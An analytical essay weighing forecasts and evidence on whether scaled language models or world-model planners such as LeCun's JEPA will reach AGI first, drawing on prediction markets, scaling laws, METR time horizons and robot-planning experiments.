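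But this market could hardly ever resolve "no" just because language models had failed. Its creator promises to extend the closing date as needed, so language models have no deadline. The market can resolve "no" only if some other technology gets to AGI or the AI community reaches a consensus that refining existing models will never work. The AAAI survey and the AISI interviews suggest that such a consensus is far away. Language models could stall for thirty years and the market would stay open, leaving people who bet "no" unpaid even though they had arguably been right.

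The conditions for "yes" are also vague. They include common sense and reasoning at the level of an average adult, and passing a recognized test of AGI such as a general Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person. This standard is far lower than Hassabis's, and some people would say that models already meet it. A price of 19% is hard to reconcile with such an easy test. Traders may have given more weight to the word "tweaking", or to how they expected the creator to rule.

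The Manifold market closest to a choice among paradigms is Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, where ML stands for machine learning. Its title borrows a phrase from a discussion with Jerry Tworek, who ran OpenAI's reasoning models team and said on leaving that transformers were "pretty clearly not" the last technology. In May 2026 the prices were:

- 7% that transformers are enough as they are
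- 50% that AGI needs breakthroughs that build on transformers
- 5% that it needs another kind of large foundation model
- 38% that it needs a paradigm shift, with LeCun's JEPA as an example

The first two options, in which transformers have a leading role, have a combined probability of 57%, compared with 44% in the February market. The gap may not mean much, partly because V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so a trader who expected JEPA to succeed could reasonably have bet on either the second option or the last. This market also had only nine traders, who had bet a total of Ṁ127 in Manifold's currency. Manifold gives each new user Ṁ1,000, so one newcomer could have changed these probabilities a lot.

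### Forecasts about broader categories

Some questions don't involve AGI. Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use* is based on a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Traders forecast whether the best AI system at a given date will still be recognizable as a modified version of the language models of 2024. In November 2025, the market had only four traders, who gave this an 80% chance for January 1, 2027, and 52% for January 1, 2030. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were more confident about a similar claim. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) lists a 92% forecast that transformers will lead most language benchmarks in January 2027, when a wager on the same claim is due.

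Another Metaculus question, Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, is broader still. Around October 2024, its 267 forecasters gave a median probability of 95%. The mean was lower, at 85%, because some forecasters gave much lower probabilities than the rest. Language models, V-JEPA 2 and the systems that Silver wants to build all use deep learning, so the forecast barely helps to choose between them.

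### The estimates side by side

| Source | Event | Condition | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Language models basically scale to AGI, or to full automation of AI research | AGI before 2035 | 65% (could imagine 30% to 90%) | 2025 |
| Greenblatt | Developers make superintelligence basically by scaling language models | None stated | About 30% | 2025 |
| Ruthenis | Language models scale to a transformative or catastrophic technology | None | About 20% | September 2025 |
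| Hassabis | AGI still needs one or two big ideas | None | About 50% | 2026 |
| Manifold | First AGI is a transformer | AGI by 2049 | 51%, then 44% | February 1 and 23, 2026 |
| Manifold | First robotic AGI is transformer-like | None; no evidence by 2100 means "no" | 31% | – |
| Manifold | Tweaking current language models leads to AGI | None; closing date can move | 19% | May 2026 |
| Manifold | Transformers are enough, or remain key with additions | None stated | 57% (7% + 50%) | May 2026 |
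| Manifold | Best AI is still a recognizable transformer language model | None | 80% for 2027, 52% for 2030 | November 2025 |
| Barnett | First AGI uses deep learning | AGI arrives | 95% (median) | About October 2024 |

Averaging the numbers in the column would be a mistake because they are probabilities of different things. Greenblatt's 65% is for language models if AGI arrives before 2035, while the 44% for transformers is for attention layers if AGI arrives by 2049. The sources also aren't independent. The description of the four-way market on transformers quotes Hassabis, so an average that included both the market and his own forecast would count some of his opinion twice.

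### From a conditional probability to an overall one

Greenblatt's 65% covers only the futures in which AGI arrives before 2035. To get an overall probability for language models, a reader has to add two numbers that he did not supply. Let *q* be the chance that AGI arrives before 2035, and *r* the chance that language models get there first if it arrives later. Assuming that AGI arrives eventually:

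P(LLM) = 0.65*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)

The values of *q* and *r* below are illustrative. With *r* = 0.2, a reader who thinks early AGI is as likely as not (*q* = 0.5) gets 0.325 + 0.10, or about 43%. A reader with *q* = 0.2 gets 0.13 + 0.16, or 29%. Both readers accept Greenblatt's estimate but conclude that language models probably won't dominate.

| | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
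| *r* = 0 | 13% | 33% | 52% |
| *r* = 0.2 | 29% | 43% | 56% |
| *r* = 0.5 | 53% | 58% | 62% |

The date matters most when *r* is low. Raising *q* by ten points adds 4.5 points to the result if *r* is 0.2, but only 1.5 if *r* is 0.5.

Published forecasts of *q* span much of the table. The blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), he gave it a 50% chance by 2034, so his *q* is about 0.5. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030 as of July 2026, which puts *q* above 0.5. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so *q* is below 0.2. These forecasters' definitions of AGI differ from each other and from Greenblatt's, so using any of their figures in the formula is an approximation.

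There is much less evidence for estimating *r*. A reader's value depends on why they expect AGI to be late, which few forecasts of AGI explain. A low value makes sense if the delay happens because language models stalled and someone had to invent a replacement. A higher value could make sense if the cause is a war, strict regulation or a shortage of chips, since those would slow every approach and language models might still lead when progress resumed.

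The formula also needs a correction if AGI might never arrive. If the chance that it arrives is 80%, with *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.2, the second term shrinks to 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2), and the total falls from 29% to 25%. Greenblatt's uncertainty about his 65% estimate has a larger effect. At *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, the total is 25% if his estimate is replaced with 30%, and 55% if it is replaced with 90%.

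None of these results is a forecast about transformative AI. In November 2025 the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was February 2039, with a quarter of the probability before February 2030 and another quarter after May 2058. This implies a chance of roughly 39% for transformative AI before 2035, but that figure can't simply be used as *q*, because Greenblatt's 65% is for AGI and a rival could take the lead afterward. If that happened in one case out of four, an arbitrary figure, a language model's 65% chance of leading at AGI would become about 49% at transformative AI, before adding any cases in which a language model overtook a rival after AGI.

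## Why might language models get there first?

The case for language models has four steps:

1. They have improved predictably as developers added computing power and data.
2. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check has added a second source of gains.
3. The largest AI companies have already committed money, hardware and staff to them.
4. If all this brings the threshold within a few years, a rival has little time to mature.

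The argument depends most on its second step. We can't tell from better text prediction which abilities will follow, companies can switch their hardware to other kinds of AI, and a short deadline hurts rivals only if language models are already close to being transformative. Much of the evidence that they are close comes from the gains reinforcement learning has produced in programming and mathematics, so the argument depends on whether those gains carry over to work that computers can't check.

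### Scale and prediction

Developers judge pretraining by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. They take the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.80 means about 45%.

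Scaling laws are formulas for how the loss falls as models grow. A common version is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other values by training smaller models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If b were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the last term. A developer can fit the curve to cheap models and forecast the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. Sarma and colleagues count this regularity among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that carry a real predictive signal.

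A language model's loss is easier to forecast than its abilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki matched losses on the company's main test set to abilities. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively step by step. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. Pachocki stressed that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

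The loss has also fallen unevenly over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI doing research.

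The change may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI's test set is a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Zvi doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but mentions a possible cause. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was.

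### Learning from tasks that a computer can check

OpenAI's figures are also good evidence for the second step. Its pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its models became far more useful. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after text prediction and from the shift to models that reason at length. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower the loss, in a list of the measure's weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*.

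When software can check the answer, for example by running a program against a set of tests, reinforcement learning can train a model without example solutions, so more computing power allows more training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction.

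Some of the speed may be temporary. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the length of tasks models could handle was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company that uses 1% of its chips for reinforcement learning can increase that share fiftyfold without buying more chips. Once the share reaches 50%, the company can at most double it before having to wait for new data centers.

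### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed a given share of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

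Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

GPT-5.2's figure was 6 hours, about half of Opus 4.6's. OpenAI's models therefore went from 4 minutes to 6 hours, a ninetyfold increase, while their pretraining loss barely changed.

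By spring 2026 the 50% horizon had reached 17 hours, according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026). When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Less than three weeks later, in May, Mythos's was measured at 3 hours 6 minutes, about double. The median expert in the survey expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, the long-run rate METR (2026) had estimated, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

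Then METR ran short of difficult tasks. It regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and even for Opus 4.6 the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Estimates for the newest models vary widely. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate 30 to 40 hours, while One Useful Thing mentions studies that suggest 17 weeks or more.

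A 17-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 17 hours, not to how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster. METR bases those times on someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows it well. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called a low bar. He complained that there were no data at 95% or 99%. The shape of METR's curve gives a rough figure for 95%. If Mythos succeeds half the time at 17 hours and 80% of the time at 3.1 hours, it should succeed 95% of the time at about half an hour.

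### Incumbents and deadlines

Language models have paying customers, data centers and large teams who know how to train them. Their developers also depend on them at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. The company also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff.

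This protects the companies more than it protects language models. A startup that builds world models can pay for coding agents too, and chips can train other kinds of network. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (2026) report, from September, shows how easily researchers can move computing power. After the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons in August 2026, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but researchers put enough chips to work on other models to make up for about 85% of the drop. Moving to a different paradigm would be harder, because much of the staff's expertise and software would lose its value. But if a world model began to look better than Gemini, Google could devote its data centers to it.

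Language models' current lead helps them most if transformative AI arrives soon, because rivals have less time to overtake them. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 5% chance that some rival becomes good enough to do so. The chance that none does is 90% over two years, 60% over ten and 36% over twenty.

### How much AI research does AI do?

If language models speed up AI research, other kinds of AI will have even less time to catch up. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised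 the work. But Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

All three could be right, because they measured different things. OpenAI counted successes among tasks researchers chose to hand over, Anthropic estimated a share of the work, and Google looked at the pace of results. Even if the work Claude led had taken no time, the other 74% would have limited the overall speed-up to 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74), unless Claude also helped people with that part. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and thinks computing power may become a tighter limit.

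METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and found a larger effect. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI research done by AI probably explains most of the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted some key evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

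An experiment from July 2026 gives a more modest picture. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. People need roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1%. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and started from a design that people had already improved dozens of times.

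### A better language model, or its replacement

OpenAI's researchers told the company that people still came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that those who work on safety and later stages of training credited people with all of them. Pretraining researchers had developed some ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Pachocki expects AI to contribute much more. He thinks it could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

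Such advances would help language models if they made text prediction take less compute or let a model learn from less data. They might also supply the one or two ideas that Hassabis thinks could be missing. But an AI good at finding neglected ideas could also find one that makes pretraining on text unnecessary.

Language models will probably benefit first from AI agents that do AI research. When an agent changes an existing training recipe, it can see within hours whether the loss falls, and reinforcement learning has made models good at tasks with that kind of feedback. A new paradigm may do worse than the old one for years, so someone has to judge whether it is worth continuing. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, whose main products are language models.

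Whether a replacement for language models would come too late depends on which milestone is used. By Greenblatt's standard, a language model that fully automates AI research would have reached AGI first, but it could then invent a different kind of AI that replaces it before the economy changes.

### Is the text running out?

If a shortage of training text stopped D from growing, adding parameters could never push the loss below E + B/Dᵇ. OpenAI's nearly flat loss from 2023 to 2025 was consistent with such a floor, but after the steep fall in 2026, it is hard to argue that pretraining has reached its limit.

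It is weaker evidence about text in general, because OpenAI measures the loss on code, which AI can write and test in huge quantities. Good examples of how to negotiate a contract or run a hospital are harder to produce. The figures also don't separate the effect of new data from the effects of bigger models or better use of old data, where Hassabis sees plenty of room for improvement.

Even a new slowdown wouldn't prove that language models had stalled. Nobody knows the value of E for OpenAI's test set. The company expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach E, but each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability.

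### Learning after release

Language models still lack the continual learning that lets a new employee get better at a job over months. Their weights normally stay the same after training, so a model begins each session without what it learned in the last one, unless its harness saved notes.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) consider continual learning the most uncertain obstacle. They use a test of ten equally weighted abilities, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories. A model with full marks for everything else would score 90%, below their 95% threshold for AGI. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but think continual learning needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, though not one as large as the arrival of pretrained transformers. Khoja gave a 50% chance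 that a company would release a model above the threshold by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The evidence since then is mixed. Hassabis still listed continual learning as unsolved in 2026, but Astra got almost full marks on ARC-AGI-3 once its harness preserved its reasoning between requests. In an unfamiliar game, good records can apparently replace much of learning. Records may not be enough for a job that takes months to master, because a model has to find the right note and fit it into its input every time, while it can use a trained skill without looking anything up.

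Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested the more direct solution of updating the model's weights while it works. If that succeeds, the result will still be a language model. The need for continual learning therefore threatens language models mainly by delaying them. A rival would benefit more if the solution required learning from experience from the start, as David Silver believes.

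### Work that is hard to check

The most serious evidence against the argument comes from ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. METR's November update contains similar results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

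Using data from inside the laboratories, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from comparing AI with different people, since an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals. But even after dividing by ten, the benchmark estimates are three to four times too long.

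Some tasks are hard for AI agents even when a computer can check the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, but only 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for code that serves models to users. Code is easier for a computer to check, but perhaps its success rates are lower because it has to work inside a large existing system, while a summary only has to satisfy its reader.

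People who think scaling will be enough can reply that models are behind on such work but still improving. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. An OpenAI pretraining researcher said they still judged ideas better than the agents did, but was not at all sure this would last.

The reply leaves open how long other fields would take to catch up with software. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A field a hundredfold behind software needs six to seven doublings to reach the same level. That takes a little over two years if horizons double every four months, and almost four if they double every seven. AGI requires the ability to do most cognitive work, not just work that can be checked, so a rival to language models would have those extra years to catch up, and longer if horizons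 double more slowly in the fields that are behind.

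## Why might systems that plan with learned world models overtake them?

Language models improve fastest at work that a computer can check, and other work could take them years longer. World-model planners can compare actions without taking them, which helps when trying things out is slow, expensive or dangerous. Yann LeCun thinks language models can't learn to do this from text. But the published results for planners come mostly from short robot tasks and simulations, and planners still struggle with long plans. To overtake language models at most cognitive work, they would also need to plan for goals that can't be shown in a photograph.

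### How a planner chooses an action

A world-model planner has three parts. The encoder, E, turns an observation x, such as a camera image, into a state z = E(x), a list of numbers that describes the situation. The predictor, P, takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state. A search procedure then looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted end state is closest to the goal.

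To predict several steps ahead, the system feeds each prediction back into the predictor. In notation close to that of *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a paper on robot planning:

ẑ₁ = P(z₀, a₁), then ẑ₂ = P(ẑ₁, a₂), and so on up to ẑₙ

Here z₀ is the current state, a₁ is the first action, and the hat marks a prediction. If g is the state that the encoder gives for a picture of the goal, the planner chooses the actions that make

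|ẑₙ − g|

as small as possible. The bars stand for the distance between two states. One way to measure it is to add up the differences between corresponding numbers, ignoring minus signs.

Suppose a robot has its open gripper around a cup and has to move the cup 10 cm to the right. The state has three numbers: the position of the gripper, the position of the cup, and a 1 if the gripper is closed or a 0 if it is open. The start is (0, 0, 0) and the goal is (10, 10, 1). The robot can either close the gripper or move it 10 cm to the right, which takes the cup along only if the gripper is closed. There are four plans with two steps:

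| Plan | Predicted end state | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Close, then move | (10, 10, 1) | 0 |
| Move, then close | (10, 0, 1) | 10 |
| Close twice | (0, 0, 1) | 20 |
| Move twice | (20, 0, 0) | 21 |

The planner picks the first plan. The robot closes its gripper, takes a new picture and plans again. With a horizon of only one step, the robot would have moved away without the cup, because moving leaves a distance of 11 while closing the gripper leaves 20.

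In real systems, people can't read the abstract states like this, and the states aren't always small. When Meta's V-JEPA 2 controls a robot, it describes each camera image with about 360,000 numbers, more than the image has pixel values. Real movements also vary continuously, so the planner can't list every plan. Instead, V-JEPA 2 draws hundreds of random candidate plans, keeps the best, draws new ones close to those, and repeats this several times.

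### Why long plans go wrong

Each prediction is slightly wrong, and the next one starts from it. Suppose every step adds an error of 1 cm and multiplies the existing error by k. After n steps the total error is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ cm

If k is 1, errors simply add up, reaching 10 cm after ten steps. If k is 1.2, the total is 26 cm after ten steps and 187 cm after twenty. Small errors tend to grow when a robot touches things. For example, a gripper that is slightly off can miss the rim of a cup, and every later prediction about the cup is then wrong.

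Taking a new picture after each action keeps the robot from acting on old errors. But the robot still chooses its first action by predicting where the whole plan will end. The search also gets harder as plans get longer, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. If the robot has two actions to choose from at each step, there are 1,024 possible ten-step plans and more than a million twenty-step plans.

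*LeMario* (Bai, 2026) describes a small planner trained on the video game Super Mario Bros. It predicted the game five steps ahead better than strong baselines and could bring Mario within two and five pixels of nearby goals. When Bai moved the goal farther into the level, Mario couldn't reliably get over the first major obstacle. Bai concluded that the model had learned to predict the game without learning how to make progress through it. The cup example has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the right first action barely reduces the distance to the goal.

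### What JEPA predicts

LeCun introduced the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) in 2022. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for something, like the states above. A JEPA predicts the embedding of what comes next, or of a missing part, instead of the thing itself.

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model that predicts pixels also has to draw every leaf on a tree, even though the leaves' exact movement is unpredictable and rarely matters to a robot. A JEPA's encoder can omit such details. AMI Labs, the company LeCun co-founded after leaving Meta, gives this as its reason for predicting abstract states. It says that generative methods have been very successful for language but work poorly on much of the data from cameras and other sensors.

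An encoder that can leave things out can also collapse, which means it gives the same output for every video. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would be useless. V-JEPA 2 guards against this by comparing its predictions with the output of a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's. Newer models use a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the encoder's outputs to spread out in a bell curve in every direction.

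JEPA has other drawbacks. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, points out that a JEPA produces no picture to inspect, whereas anyone watching a generated video can notice that a chair has vanished. The original predictor also gives only one future, so if a glass could fall off either side of a table, its prediction might match neither outcome. Another version represents several possible futures, but according to the survey, researchers have tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

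### LeCun's argument against language models

LeCun doesn't deny that language models are useful. He told Wired that they are becoming really good at writing code and will probably help wherever code helps, but that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. His argument has roughly three parts:

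- A model trained to predict text learns the structure of language, and may lack knowledge of the things that the language is about.
- Planning requires a prediction of what will happen after an action. A text predictor learns what a writer would probably put next, which is a different question.
- The physical world is continuous, noisy and partly unpredictable, so the method that worked for words won't work for it.

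Recent progress has weakened the second part most. Reinforcement learning already teaches language models from the results of their actions, and the best can now complete many software tasks that take people more than a day. This probably requires some kind of planning, even if the models plan by writing out their reasoning instead of searching over predicted states. LeCun could still be right that planning with a separate predictor would be more reliable or need less data.

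The claim about physical understanding is better supported. Transformer notes that language models have read every book about driving but can't drive a car, while a teenager in Florida needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a license. But Waymo's cars, which learn from experience, have needed more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. This suggests that learning from the physical world isn't enough to match human efficiency either.

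LeCun also argues that planners are easier to control. VentureBeat's *three ways ai is learning to understand the physical world* reports that he told Newsweek people can give them goals and "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". This is true only if the planner's predictions are accurate and the goal covers everything people care about. In the cup example, nothing in the goal stops the robot from knocking over a glass on the way.

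### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented test of a JEPA planner on real robots. The team trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the system predict the missing embeddings. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on roughly 62 hours of robot recordings. The recordings included failures, and the team didn't tell the system which attempts had succeeded.

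They then ran the planner on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, without further training. For comparison they used Octo, a 2024 model that imitates recorded robot movements instead of planning. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
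| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The planner did at least as well as Octo on every task, although Octo had first trained on more than a million robot recordings and the planner on about 23,000. But the samples are small, and an 80% success rate in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from just under 60% to just over 90%. Strangely, the planner succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it.

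One explanation may be that the system got more help with placing. The team gave it one picture of the goal for grasping but three for picking and placing, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. The system spent four steps on the first picture, ten on the second and four on the third. People had therefore already divided the task into parts, which a planner with a one-step horizon can't do in the cup example. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

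Planning took about 16 seconds per action, so 18 actions would take almost five minutes. A planner that the team built from Nvidia's video generator, Cosmos, took four minutes per action, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates in each round. It never succeeded in placing either object.

### What AMI Labs has shown since

LeCun and Michael Rabbat, two of the V-JEPA 2 researchers, later co-founded AMI Labs. The company has begun work in manufacturing and biomedicine but has not announced a product. Rabbat said at a recent conference that its work was still in the research stage, and later wrote that the company had no plans to announce products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. The newest public evidence therefore comes from papers by LeCun and his collaborators rather than from AMI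 systems in use.

In one of these, from May 2026, David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that a recent kind of JEPA can recover the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. They also proved that planning with the learned states gives the same actions as planning with the true ones. But both results require the true variables to follow a bell curve and the training data to cover the possible situations evenly.

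The second condition is hard to meet. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a test with a simulated two-jointed arm. The learned states accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, but never more than 50% when the data came from an arm pursuing goals. People and robots usually move to achieve something, so most recordings of useful work are also goal-directed. A stress test that LeCun's group published the same week found current models brittle.

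In October, *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reported a large improvement in planning on simulated tasks. Balestriero is a co-author, but this isn't an AMI Labs paper. Earlier planners begin their search with random movements. LeWAM also learns what people or robots did in similar situations, uses that to suggest plans, and then improves them with its world model. Across ten tasks it reached the goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for an earlier JEPA planner, and on four tasks it planned 32 times as fast.

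With goals 100 steps away, LeWAM succeeded 46.2% of the time on four tasks, compared with 10.9% for the earlier planner. This is quick progress on long plans, but LeWAM still misses more than half of these distant goals, while it reaches most nearby ones. Each step is also only a small movement, so these plans are hardly comparable to the software projects that language models complete.

In another study, published on October 29, LeCun and Balestriero compared a small model with a language model 660 times larger. They concluded that the small one forms a better picture of the world, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*. That would support LeCun's view that size can't replace the right training. However, a better internal picture helps a system overtake language models only if the system can use it to do more work.

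### Other systems called world models

Many products called world models, like Google's Genie 3, don't plan. Transformer reports that AI agents can explore Genie 3's scenes for only a few minutes and can do little more than walk and jump. World Labs, founded by the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, has said that such generators, including one of its own models, capture "what a viewer would see, not what is".

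World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces the company's newer model, which takes in text, images, video and 3D data. It can produce up to a minute of video or reconstruct a real place from photographs. World Labs hopes its models will help robots plan, but generating a scene isn't enough for a robot to decide what to do in it.

A generator can become part of a planner if someone adds actions and a search, as the V-JEPA 2 team did with Cosmos. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, is close to the boundary between the two. A user supplies a scene and describes an action in words. The model predicts how its internal state will change and then turns the result into video that people can check, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). An agent could compare several such videos before acting. The agent and PAN 2 together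 would then be a world-model planner by the definition used here, or a hybrid if the agent were a language model.

This matters for forecasts. If Genie's successors became the standard way to make video games, someone could say that world models dominated an industry, even though LeCun's idea about planning had played no part.

### GPT-2 and the missing data

Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-2, an early language model, appeared in February 2019, seven and a half years before GPT-6 Astra. At the same pace, world models would reach the equivalent of GPT-6 Astra in early 2034. They could get there sooner because much more computing power is available now, or later because suitable data is harder to find.

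Ordinary video is plentiful, but recordings that show what someone did, ideally from that person's point of view, are scarce. Mint's *Bots in the real world* reports that the delivery company DoorDash pays its workers to film themselves folding laundry or washing dishes. Humyn Labs, a startup that records people working in factories, warehouses, farms and homes, reached annualized revenue of more than $50 million within six months, according to Srivastav's *AI startup Humyn Labs raises $47 million in Series A funding round*. Its customers also include leading AI labs, so the new data won't help only the rivals of language models.

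V-JEPA 2 partly addresses the shortage of robot data, because it learned mostly from ordinary video and needed only 62 hours of robot recordings. But all of those recordings showed one type of arm at a table. If every machine and workplace needs that many hours of its own, collecting them would be easy for a factory but hard for a general-purpose robot, which has to work in many places.

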